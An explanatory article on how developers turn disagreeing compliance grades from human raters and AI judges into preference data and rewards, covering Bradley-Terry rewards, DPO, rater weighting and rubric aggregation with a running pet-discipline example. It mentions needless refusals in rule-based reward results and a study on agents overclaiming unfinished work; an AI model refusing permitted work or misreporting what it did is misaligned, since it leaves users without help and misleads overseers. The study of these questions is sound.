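# Turning Conflicting Compliance Labels into Preference Data and Rewards

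## From a written specification to a reward

A behavior specification is a document that sets out how a language model should behave, including which requests it should refuse, how it should weigh a user's wishes against possible harm, and what tone it should take. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes one for its Claude models that it calls a constitution. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026) that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, though little independent guidance exists on how to write them.

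Developers also use these documents to train models. People or AI systems grade a model's responses against the text, and the grades become a training signal. The graders often disagree, and a training algorithm can use their disagreement only after it has been converted to a number. Someone has to decide whether a three-to-two vote counts as a full win or as something less. That decision affects the trained model's confidence on the requests that divided the graders.

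### Specifications and compliance labels

A provision is a single rule or principle in a specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. For gray areas, the Model Spec adds decision rubrics (considerations to weigh) and short worked examples, usually with one compliant response and one violation. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response provides the plan, while the violating response raises ethical questions for the user to consider first.

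In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both moved away from rules and toward judgment. Anthropic calls *Claude’s Constitution* "the final authority on our vision for Claude", and *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) stresses that the text explains the reasons behind the company's intentions. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) describes the constitution as 84 pages meant to instill good judgment, rather than a hard-coded list of rules. In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the Model Spec around five values so that models can use good judgment where their instructions run out. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the new version similar in practice to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, which teach little about difficult cases. If that is right, graders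 still have to settle those cases by their own reading.

A compliance label is one grader's verdict on whether, or how far, a response follows the specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI produces these labels when it measures its models. An AI grader receives the Model Spec, the conversation and a short rubric, and gives a score from 1 to 7 with a rationale. The evaluation takes the median of five such scores and counts a 6 or 7 as compliant. Some verdicts are easy. If a developer limits a bot to one haiku per response and the user asks for three, any response other than one haiku fails. All five scores come from the same grader, so their spread shows how consistent that grader is, not how much people or other AI judges would disagree.

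The raters or AI judges who label the same item form a panel. When their labels conflict, the item is contested. The rater split is the share of raters on each side, and p is the share on the side that most of the rater pool takes.

### A running example

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a prompt in which a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. The prompt comes from MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons between pairs of responses. Suppose a developer collects labels on two responses to it. Response A answers the question, while Response B declines and suggests other ways to train the animal.

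As an invented example, suppose that 60% of the rater pool favors A (p = 0.6), each panel has five raters, and the developer trains with beta = 0.1, where beta is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. MultiPref itself has four raters per pair.

A rater who favors A might cite the Model Spec's instruction to assume best intentions, and a rater who favors B might cite its restrictions on harm. With a pool of raters divided 60 to 40, about 91% of random five-person panels will return conflicting labels for this pair.

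### From labels to a reward

Most training methods use preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for which is better. Raters can compare the two directly, or the developer can derive the comparison from separate compliance labels by ranking a compliant response above a non-compliant one. The label is hard if it marks one response as better with certainty, and soft if it gives a probability, such as 0.6, that one response is better.

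One route from pairs to behavior goes through a reward model, which learns from the labels to give any response a score. The standard link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses, and their difference is the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of about 0.41 gives 0.6, and a margin of about 2.2 gives 0.9. The probability depends only on the margin, so adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change it.

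Training with hard labels minimizes −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser), summed over the pairs. For any single pair, this loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the label alone does not stop the margin at 0.41.

The developer then trains the policy, the language model that will actually respond to users, to earn high rewards. Reward alone would let the policy drift anywhere the scores happen to be high, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty:

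expected reward − beta × KL(policy, starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model. A small beta lets it move further. The policy that maximizes this objective satisfies a simple relation, in which π is the policy's probability for a response and π_ref is the starting model's:

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × e^((r_A − r_B) / beta)

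Beta has a large effect in the running example. A reward margin of 0.405 matches the raters' 60/40 split. Dividing it by a beta of 0.1 gives 4.05, and e^4.05 is about 58, so the optimal policy's odds of producing A over B are about 58 times the starting model's. If the starting model produced A and B equally often, the optimal policy would produce A about 98% of the time it gave one of the two. With a beta of 1, the figure would be 60%. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but an accurate 60/40 reward can still produce a policy that almost always gives the response the majority preferred.

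Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. The method solves the relation above for the reward. Up to a term that is the same for every response to a prompt, the reward equals beta × log(π / π_ref). Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels the shared term and leaves a loss that depends only on the policy and its starting point:

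DPO loss = −log sigmoid(beta × [log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l))])

Here w is the preferred response and l is the rejected one. The bracket measures how much more the policy has raised the probability of w than that of l since training began. A DPO dataset is a list of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. This format has no field for how many raters agreed, so any conflict among them has to be handled by choosing a winner, setting a soft target, weighting the pair, or dropping it.

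A reward model is calibrated when the probabilities it predicts match the shares of raters who choose each response. Across all the pairs where a calibrated model gives one response a probability of 0.6, about 60% of raters choose that response. On the pet question, a prediction of 0.95 for A would be badly calibrated, even though most raters in the pool do prefer A.

A prediction of 0.6 can also arise for two reasons. One is a true rater split, where about 40% of raters will keep choosing B on the pet question however many the developer asks. The other is model ignorance, where the model is uncertain because it had too little training data. More data reduces this uncertainty and may show that nearly everyone agrees.

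### How often raters and judges disagree

Direct evidence on compliance labels from human panels is thin. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, audited models against their developers' published specifications, mostly with AI judges. As a check, they asked three people to label 60 responses as compliant or not with individual statements from the Model Spec. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the raw agreement between two raters for the agreement chance would produce:

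kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. The three pairs of human raters had kappas of 0.226, −0.023 and 0.014. Each person's average kappa with the three AI judges was 0.249, 0.173 and 0.001. On average, the people agreed with the AI judges at least as well as with each other.

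Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low kappa values to most responses being compliant. Raters can indeed agree often and still have a low kappa when one label dominates. Two raters who each mark a random 90% of responses as compliant will agree on 82% of them and have a kappa of zero. But this only partly defends the labels, because a kappa near zero also means that the raters' few "non-compliant" verdicts coincided little more than chance would predict, and a model would learn what to avoid from those verdicts. With 60 responses, it would be unwise to rely on the exact values to defend or reject the labels.

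*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) makes a much larger comparison, using only AI judges. It generated requests that force a trade-off between two values, collected responses from five OpenAI models, and had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each grade the responses against the full Model Spec. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the same chance correction to more than two raters, was 0.42, usually read as moderate agreement.

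Differences in strictness explain only part of this. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but would still prepare the children for college, and the response supplied an outline. o3 passed it because the outline contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories breached the provision on factual accuracy. On a question about how banks assess loan risk, Claude 4 Sonnet was the more lenient judge. It accepted an educational example, while o3 objected that the example lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Correcting each judge for its average harshness would resolve neither conflict. The paper attributes most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the provisions rather than to judges overlooking something.

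In the same study, the failure rate depended heavily on the rule for combining the judges' verdicts. Among the requests on which the OpenAI models' responses diverged most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote and 49.4% of the time when a single judge's objection was enough to fail a response.

These requests were designed to be hard, so ordinary requests should produce less conflict. The judges are also 2025 models, and both studies used 2025 versions of the Model Spec. We don't know whether graders agree more or less under the 2026 texts, though a text that requires more judgment plausibly gives them more to disagree about. In a separate comparison of the public's views with the Model Spec, OpenAI found that people agreed with an AI ranker applying the document about 80% of the time. The company adds that the ranker had earlier been trained on human preference data,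 which probably influenced how it interpreted the document.

The best evidence on why people disagree comes from general preference data, where raters say which response they like better and aren't asked about compliance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations behind two such datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters score each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The team called a pair diverging if raters disagreed on which response was better, excluding pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who found it significantly better.

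They then sorted samples of the diverging pairs by cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over capabilities | 4% | 4% |
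| One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The sorting involved judgment, and when three of the researchers labeled the same pairs independently, their kappa was just under 0.6. Still, the table is evidence against the common assumption that a dissenting label is a mistake. Errors in the responses contribute to at most a quarter of the cases, and differences of taste or interpretation are far more common. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models nevertheless scored one response above the other by about as much on diverging pairs as on agreed ones, and that AI judges picked a winner about as often.

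Neither 39% nor 24% is the rate of conflict over compliance. A specification can settle some matters of taste in advance. For instance, the April 2025 Model Spec said that refusals should typically be one sentence long and never preachy, so a rater who enjoys a long, sympathetic refusal should still mark it down. Other disputes remain even when there is a rule, because the raters disagree about which provision governs the request. The pet question, which the paper classifies under refusals over safety, looks like one of these.

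## Recording the labels and turning them into comparisons

Once five raters have graded the two responses to the pet question, it is safer for the developer to store each rater's verdict and compute the majority when needed than to store only the majority verdict. A 3–2 vote, a 4–1 vote and a unanimous vote would all be recorded as "A is better", and the counts could not be recovered. Soft labels, weights and most rules for dropping contested items need those counts, so a developer who wanted to try one of these later would have to pay for the labeling again.

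### What to keep for each label

| Field | Example entry for one rater | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Rater 4 | Shows whether the same people dissent each time |
| Grade for each response | A: 2, B: 6, on a scale of 1 to 7 | Preserves the size of the gap |
| Direct comparison | B better (or A better, tie, cannot tell) | Separates indifference from uncertainty |
| Provision cited | Restrictions on harm | Shows whether raters applied different rules |
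| Reason | "Explains how to hit an animal" | Helps to catch misreadings |
| Specification version | October 2026 | Identifies labels to redo after a revision |
| Order of display | B first | Exposes a habit of picking the first response |
| AI judge's settings | None (human rater) | Model version, prompt and temperature all affect verdicts |

If raters grade each provision separately, the record should have one grade per provision. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, comes close to this level of detail. Each annotation contains a preference between two responses, labels for whether each response leaks sensitive information or omits something relevant, and a written rationale. But the median prompt has only two annotators, which is too few to estimate how raters split.

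Rater IDs can explain conflicts that look like noise. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives the example of two annotators with strong, opposite preferences about coffee temperature. Their pooled comparisons look close to 50/50 over a wide range of temperatures, and a model that treats them as one person captures neither one's preferences. The researchers separated the two without IDs in this toy case, but the same approach failed at a larger scale.

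The "cannot tell" option matters because some raters think the specification allows either answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing such raters to pick one option loses information. In their experiment on toxicity ratings, the AI judge they selected with the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. They suggest adding a "Maybe" option or letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

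### From grades to pairs

The usual conversion makes the response with the higher grade the winner. Pairs with equal grades have no winner and are normally dropped when training on hard labels.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared converting ratings into preferences with asking for preferences directly. The study collected ratings of single responses from 1 to 7 and, independently, rankings of the same responses in pairs. On 500 pairs labeled by people, the two formats agreed 40.6% of the time. In about 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14% they produced opposite winners. Some of this is probably ordinary disagreement between people, and the responses came from a weak 2023 model. Still, converted ratings and direct comparisons are different measurements, so a dataset that contains both should record the source of each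 preference.

A conversion rule can also discard most of the data. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge label responses to legal questions on whether they attempted an answer, stayed faithful to the supplied documents, were correct and were complete. When the documents contained the answer, the team compared two responses on these criteria in that order, and the first difference decided the winner. When the documents didn't contain the answer, a response that declined to answer beat one that tried. The rule produced a winner in 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons, and the team discarded the other 66% as ties.

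Dropping ties changes the apparent split. If five raters answer A, A, tie, tie and B, A has 67% of the vote without the ties and 60% if each tie counts as half a vote for each side. A "cannot tell" should count for neither side, since the rater expressed no view. An agreed tie differs from a split between raters, although both average to 0.5, and Zhang and colleagues analyze the two separately. Ties are especially common when AI judges grade responses one at a time, because their scores bunch near the top of the scale, as *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found across 12 judge models.

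The order of operations matters too. Here is one set of grades that the panel might give on the pet question:

| Rater | Grade for A | Grade for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | A |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | A |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | B |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | B |
| Mean of the grades | 4.4 | 5.4 | B |
| Median of the grades | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| Vote after each rater ranks the pair | 3 votes | 2 votes | A |

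B wins on the mean because raters 4 and 5 saw a serious violation in A, while the other three only slightly preferred A. The median, which OpenAI uses to combine repeated scores in its evaluations, produces no preference pair. If we convert each rater's scores into a preference before combining them, A wins 3–2.

Averaging assumes that a four-point gap means the same thing to every rater, and four times as much as a one-point gap. Ranking each rater's grades before combining them ignores the size of the gap, but it doesn't depend on how each person uses the scale. It also estimates the rater split, which a calibrated reward model should predict, so the worked example continues with the 3–2 vote. A developer who wants severe violations to outweigh mild preferences has a reason to use the mean instead, and can do so if the original grades were kept.

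### When different panels grade the two responses

Every rater in the table graded both responses. If one panel grades A and another grades B, a difference in strictness between the panels can look like a difference in quality between the responses. Suppose both responses deserve a 4.5, but A's panel is half a point lenient and B's is half a point strict. A gets a 5 and B gets a 4, so the conversion records a preference for A that no rater holds. When the same rater grades both, any constant leniency raises both grades equally and cancels out in the comparison.

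These differences can be large. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI judges score the same student essays and found that their average severity differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, equivalent to about 1.3 points on a scale of 1 to 7. The judges' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation alone would not have revealed the differences in severity. All five model version changes in the study also shifted severity, by up to 133 points, so the record should include the judge's version.

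The safest approach is to compare only responses that the same rater has graded. Where that isn't possible, a developer can estimate each rater's severity and subtract it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use the many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. Adapted to compliance grades, it would be:

log(P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is how well the response complies, δ is how demanding the provision is, α is the rater's severity and τ_k is the threshold for grade k. If one rater is stricter than another by one unit of α, that rater's odds of giving the higher of two adjacent grades are lower by a factor of about 2.7. Estimating severity requires overlap between panels. If two panels share no raters and no responses, we cannot tell from the grades whether one panel was stricter or saw worse responses. Even a good estimate removes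 only a rater's general offset. When Sunkavalli calibrated AI judges against human scores, the offset disappeared but disagreements about particular essays remained.

### Weighting raters by reliability

A developer may want to give more weight to votes from more careful raters. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the classic method for this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They worked with medical records, where observers make different errors and a patient's true answer may be unknown.

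The method assumes that every item has one true label, that each rater has fixed probabilities of reporting each label when a given label is true, and that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. It uses the current error rates to compute the probability of each possible true label for every item, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. It repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

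In the simplest case, there are two labels, A and B, both equally likely in advance, and each rater has a single accuracy a. Each vote then has a weight of log(a / (1 − a)), and subtracting B's total weight from A's gives the log-odds that A is the true label. Suppose three raters who are each 60% accurate choose A, and two who are each 90% accurate choose B. The odds are then 81 (9²) to about 3.4 (1.5³) in favor of B, so B has a 96% probability of being the true label even though more raters chose A.

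This makes sense for the rule about one haiku per response, where a dissenting rater has probably miscounted, but much less sense for the pet question. Without an answer key, the method can estimate a rater's accuracy only from how well their votes fit everyone else's, so it gives less weight to people who consistently hold a minority reading of the specification. Its confidence also grows with the size of the panel. If 100 raters, each 60% accurate, vote 60 to 40 for A, the model's probability that A is the true answer is about 99.97%. Using that probability as a soft label would turn a lasting 60/40 disagreement into near-certainty.

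The estimates also need plenty of data. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) argues that a few hundred items are too few to estimate a full error table for each AI judge, and proposes a model with one sensitivity parameter and a set of rating thresholds per judge. This model matched or beat Dawid-Skene on large datasets, and its advantage grew as the datasets got smaller. When some items have known answers, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shrinks the weights of judges with short track records. A judge with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 gets a weight of log(10/2), about 1.6, rather than log 9, about 2.2.

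### One verdict or several from an AI judge

An AI judge can give different verdicts on identical inputs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of responses ten times each at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimize randomness, and its verdict changed at least once on 20% of the pairs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of verdicts changed on an identical rerun.

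Both studies compared models of fairly similar quality, and verdicts are more consistent when the question is clearer. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged eight times per case whether an AI agent had admitted to leaving work incomplete, and its verdicts were unanimous in 91.1% of 774 cases. Many verdicts can be needed when the call is close. Yagubyan (*The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models on closely matched responses and found that it took an average of 11 verdicts for the majority to match the result of 50 verdicts with 95% probability.

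*COMPORCA* (Glass and Miron, 2026) is the largest test of repeated compliance labels. It used an open-weight model, LongCat-2.0, to label all 4.2 million examples in a training dataset five times. "Compliance" here means delivering what the user asked for, rather than following a behavior specification. Each pass flagged between 2.7% and 3.2% of the examples as noncompliant, but only 1.28% were flagged in every pass. Between 52% and 60% of the flags from any one pass were therefore missing from at least one other pass, even though pairs of passes agreed on about 98% of all examples.

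Repeating the judgment did not make the labels more accurate. People also labeled 450 of the examples, chosen to include many unstable ones. A single pass agreed with the human label 83.3% of the time, and the majority of five passes agreed 82.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 92.0% only when Glass and Miron dropped every example on which the passes differed. The share of passes that flagged an example was also a poor estimate of the probability that it was noncompliant. People judged 55.3% of the examples flagged by only one of the five passes to be noncompliant, although these examples were a small part of the sample.

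A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, received the same instructions and flagged only 19.5% of a sample that LongCat-2.0 had flagged unanimously. Most of the disagreements were over responses saying the supplied text didn't contain the answer, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually counted as compliant. Five passes by one judge would not reveal these disagreements, so the record should list them as five repeats from one rater rather than as ratings from five different raters.

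### Training a judge to predict the split

Another option is to ask the judge for a probability directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two small open models to state the probability that one response is better, aiming to match the split in a population of raters. They tried two methods, each with 50,000 labels.

Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs, each with ten labels, trained the model to output the observed share. With m raters, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/m. For the pet question, the standard error is about 0.22 with five raters and 0.15 with ten.

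Reinforcement learning used 50,000 pairs with one label each. If the model states a probability q and the label is y (1 or 0), the reward is 1 − (q − y)². Averaged over raters, this equals:

1 − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The average is highest when q = p, so the model can learn the split without seeing two labels for the same pair. On the pet question, stating 0.6 earns 0.76 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.60.

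Reinforcement learning predicted the splits better. For Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error was 0.076, compared with 0.097 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.122 for estimating the split from 30 repeated verdicts by the untrained model. Simply rescaling the untrained model's confidence gave an error of 0.084, so much of the gain didn't require retraining the judge. An error of 0.076 still corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points, which would often mean predicting the wrong majority for a 60/40 split. Training also made verdicts less sensitive to the order of the responses. When the order was swapped, the other model, Qwen-2.5-7B, gave consistent verdicts 50% of the time before training and 90% afterwards.

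The bigger limitation is that the labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than from people. The model played randomly chosen roles, such as a safety advocate, a champion of concision or an everyday user. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on human labels, where the trained Gemma model matched the majority of three people 73% of the time, against 66% for GPT-4. But that test doesn't measure how well a judge predicts the size of the minority. A developer who wants to use such a judge's probabilities would need to check them on pairs with many human labels each.

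### Whether other judges produce the same pairs

Disagreement over grades affects training only if it changes the resulting pairs. Franzone and colleagues had three other AI judges relabel all 2,400 legal responses and then applied the same conversion rule. Of the 1,220 pairs, 1,119 (91.7%) kept the same winner and 15 (1.2%) reversed. The remaining 86 most likely became ties.

The reversal rate is low largely because many pairs were easy to judge. In 957 of the pairs, the winner depended only on whether a response attempted an answer, and the judges agreed about that 99.9% of the time. The other 263 pairs depended on faithfulness, correctness or completeness, and the reported percentages imply that only about 62% of them kept their winner. Judges would also easily see that Response A answers the pet question and Response B declines. The legal study used a rule that settled in advance which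 of those was better, but the raters of the pet question disagree about exactly that.

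## Grading each provision separately before combining

Raters 4 and 5 gave Response A low grades on the pet question, but a single overall grade doesn't record which provision they thought it breached. A developer can find out by asking for one judgment per provision, then combine the judgments with an explicit formula. The formula replaces the weighing each rater does privately when giving an overall grade. The developer must also decide how far success on one provision can make up for failure on another and whether to combine judgments across raters or across provisions first, and either decision can reverse the final label.

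### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI developed an early version of this approach, described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). When annotators gave overall rankings to responses to requests about self-harm, some favored responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The team replaced the overall judgment with propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language".

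Rules then define which combinations of propositions are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request. If the model should refuse, a brief apology with a clear refusal is ideal, a judgmental refusal is less good, and providing the forbidden content is unacceptable. A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and a weighted sum of these estimates is added to an ordinary reward:

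R_total = R_helpful + Σ w_i φ_i

R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ_i is an estimated probability, and w_i is its weight. To set the weights, the team generated four responses of known rank for each of about 6,700 prompts and minimized this loss over the resulting pairs:

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The loss reaches zero once the better response leads by 1, while the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the margin grows. People labeled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's prompts.

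Mu and colleagues compared the resulting rule-based policy with one trained on human safety rankings. In a human evaluation by members of the research team, the rule-based policy avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and needless refusals 97.0% of the time. The policy trained on human rankings scored 100% and 84.7%. F1, which combines the two rates, was 97.1 for the rule-based policy and 91.7 for the policy trained on rankings. A policy trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, slightly below the rule-based policy.

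The method needs a capable grader. The largest model judged the propositions with 93.6% accuracy, and the smallest with 43.8%. The method also needs a settled policy, and Mu and colleagues assumed that the relevant people had already agreed on which requests the model should refuse.

### Four ways to combine the grades

More recent methods usually write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading responses to one prompt, and have an AI judge check each criterion. One provision may produce several criteria. Here is an invented rubric for the pet question, with grades from a judge who thinks that A breaches the restrictions on harm:

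| Criterion | Type | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no instructions for hurting an animal | Hard rule | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers the question asked | Principle | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives practical detail | Principle | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids moralizing | Principle | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The most common formula is the weighted sum, where s_i is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't:

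R = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

A earns 6 of 9 points and B earns 5, so A wins despite breaking the hard rule.

A veto prevents this by multiplying the sum by m, which is 0 if the response fails any essential criterion and 1 otherwise:

R = m × Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this rule that also sets the reward to zero if a response earns only partial credit on two or more essential criteria.

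The ordered rule considers hard rules first and uses principles to separate responses that meet equally many of them. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, write it as:

S = number of hard rules met + Σ (principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

Each principle has a score from 0 to 100, so the second term is always less than 1, and perfect scores on every principle cannot make up for one broken hard rule. Meeting one hard rule can still make up for breaking another, because the formula only counts how many are met. A response that breaks a rule against serious harm ties with one that breaks a word limit, if both meet the same number of hard rules and score equally on the principles.

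The fourth option is a holistic score, where the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one number. The judge can treat a serious breach as fatal without a formula, but the developer can't see how it weighed the criteria.

The table below shows the rewards under the three explicit formulas. The last column uses the first section's relation between rewards and the optimal policy, with beta = 0.1.

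| Rule | Reward for A | Reward for B | Effect on the optimal policy's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.67 | 0.56 | A becomes about 3 times as likely relative to B |
| Veto | 0 | 0.56 | B becomes about 260 times as likely relative to A |
| Ordered rule | 0.99 | 1.33 | B becomes about 30 times as likely relative to A |

The rules therefore differ both in which response they favor and in how strongly they train the policy toward it. A rubric reward has no natural scale, and these margins are not calibrated to the share of raters who prefer A.

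A veto also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. Yu and colleagues report that their judge is 95.0% accurate on individual criteria. If a rubric had five essential criteria and the judge made independent errors at that rate, a fully compliant response would pass all five only 77% of the time and receive no reward the other 23%.

### Combining raters first or provisions first

With a panel, the developer has a verdict from every rater on every provision. Suppose that three raters judge a response against two provisions, and that a compliant response must satisfy both:

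| Rater | Satisfies provision 1 | Satisfies provision 2 | Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each provision passes by two votes to one, but only one of the three raters finds the response compliant overall. The response therefore passes if the panel votes on each provision separately, but fails if it votes on the raters' overall verdicts.

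The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager identified this problem in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit later named the general problem the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) retell Kornhauser and Sager's example, in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. When three judges vote in the pattern above, the defendant loses if the court counts votes on the two issues and wins if it counts votes on liability. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) quote Kornhauser and Sager's admission that they had "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed".

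The conflict between majority verdicts on individual provisions and on the whole response can be more extreme with more provisions. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each necessary premise (the danger is serious, the measure would work, the loss is bearable) has the support of two employees, but all three reject the proposal because each doubts a different premise. Similarly, a response could pass each of three provisions by majority even though no rater considers it compliant overall. If each rater has an independent 10% chance of seeing a breach in each of ten provisions, about 90% of raters will pass any given provision, but only about 35% will pass the response on all ten.

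List and Pettit prove that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee that a group's judgments are complete, consistent and closed under logical deduction if it accepts every rational combination of individual judgments, treats all members alike, and decides every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. A group must sometimes overrule its members on some question or accept collective judgments that contradict each other.

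Voting on provisions first overrules the raters' overall verdicts, but the final label always follows from the recorded reasons, and the specification determines how the provisions combine. It also makes careless raters' errors less likely to fail a compliant response. Suppose that three raters each judge two provisions, and each judgment is correct 80% of the time, with independent errors. A compliant response passes about 80% of the time if they vote on provisions first and about 70% if they vote on overall verdicts. A response that breaches one provision also passes slightly more often, 9% of the time rather than 7%. Voting on provisions is never stricter, because a majority that accepts the whole response must also accept it on each provision.

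Voting on overall verdicts estimates how the raters are split. In the example, only one third of the raters find the response compliant, and a "compliant" label would hide that. Voting on verdicts is easier to defend when raters persistently interpret the rules differently, while voting on each provision suits checkable rules such as the limit of one haiku.

A plain average gives the same score whether you average each rater's judgments or each provision's first. In the table, the three raters judge that the response satisfies 100%, 50% and 50% of the provisions, for a mean of 67%. Averaging the provisions' pass rates also gives 67%. The order matters once the formula includes a majority vote or a veto. Applying a veto to each rater's judgments and then averaging gives the response 0.33, while taking a majority on each provision and then applying the veto gives it 1.

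On the pet question, the panel may agree about everything except harm. Both orders then give the same 3–2 split. Separate grades would show the developer where the panel disagrees, but would not resolve the disagreement.

### CoVal and its crowd-written criteria

All the raters above use the same list of provisions. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked the public to help write the list. They recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each up to 20 synthetic prompts. The prompts covered principles in the February 2025 Model Spec that people could plausibly see as matters of value. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses and rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else rated.

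After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The team released it in two forms. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, including those that conflict, an average of 15.4 per prompt. CoVal-core keeps at most four per prompt. To produce it, the team used a language model and human review to rewrite each criterion in positive form, merge duplicates, and select the highest-rated criteria compatible with each other.

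One prompt asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Its full rubric has 13 criteria, and the core version has four:

- Cite evidence from real pilots and academic studies.
- Present the pros and cons thoroughly so that the user can form a conclusion.
- Do not imply that poorer people are lazy.
- Discuss the effects on work incentives, including how a subsistence-level income could preserve them.

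The core rubric omits two requests, one for a short history of the idea and one to stay neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming. It also leaves the conclusion to the user, though one participant wanted the response to weigh both sides and reach its own conclusion.

CoVal-full scores a response by adding up the criteria it meets:

score = Σ (mean rating_i × n_i^(1/4)) / highest achievable score

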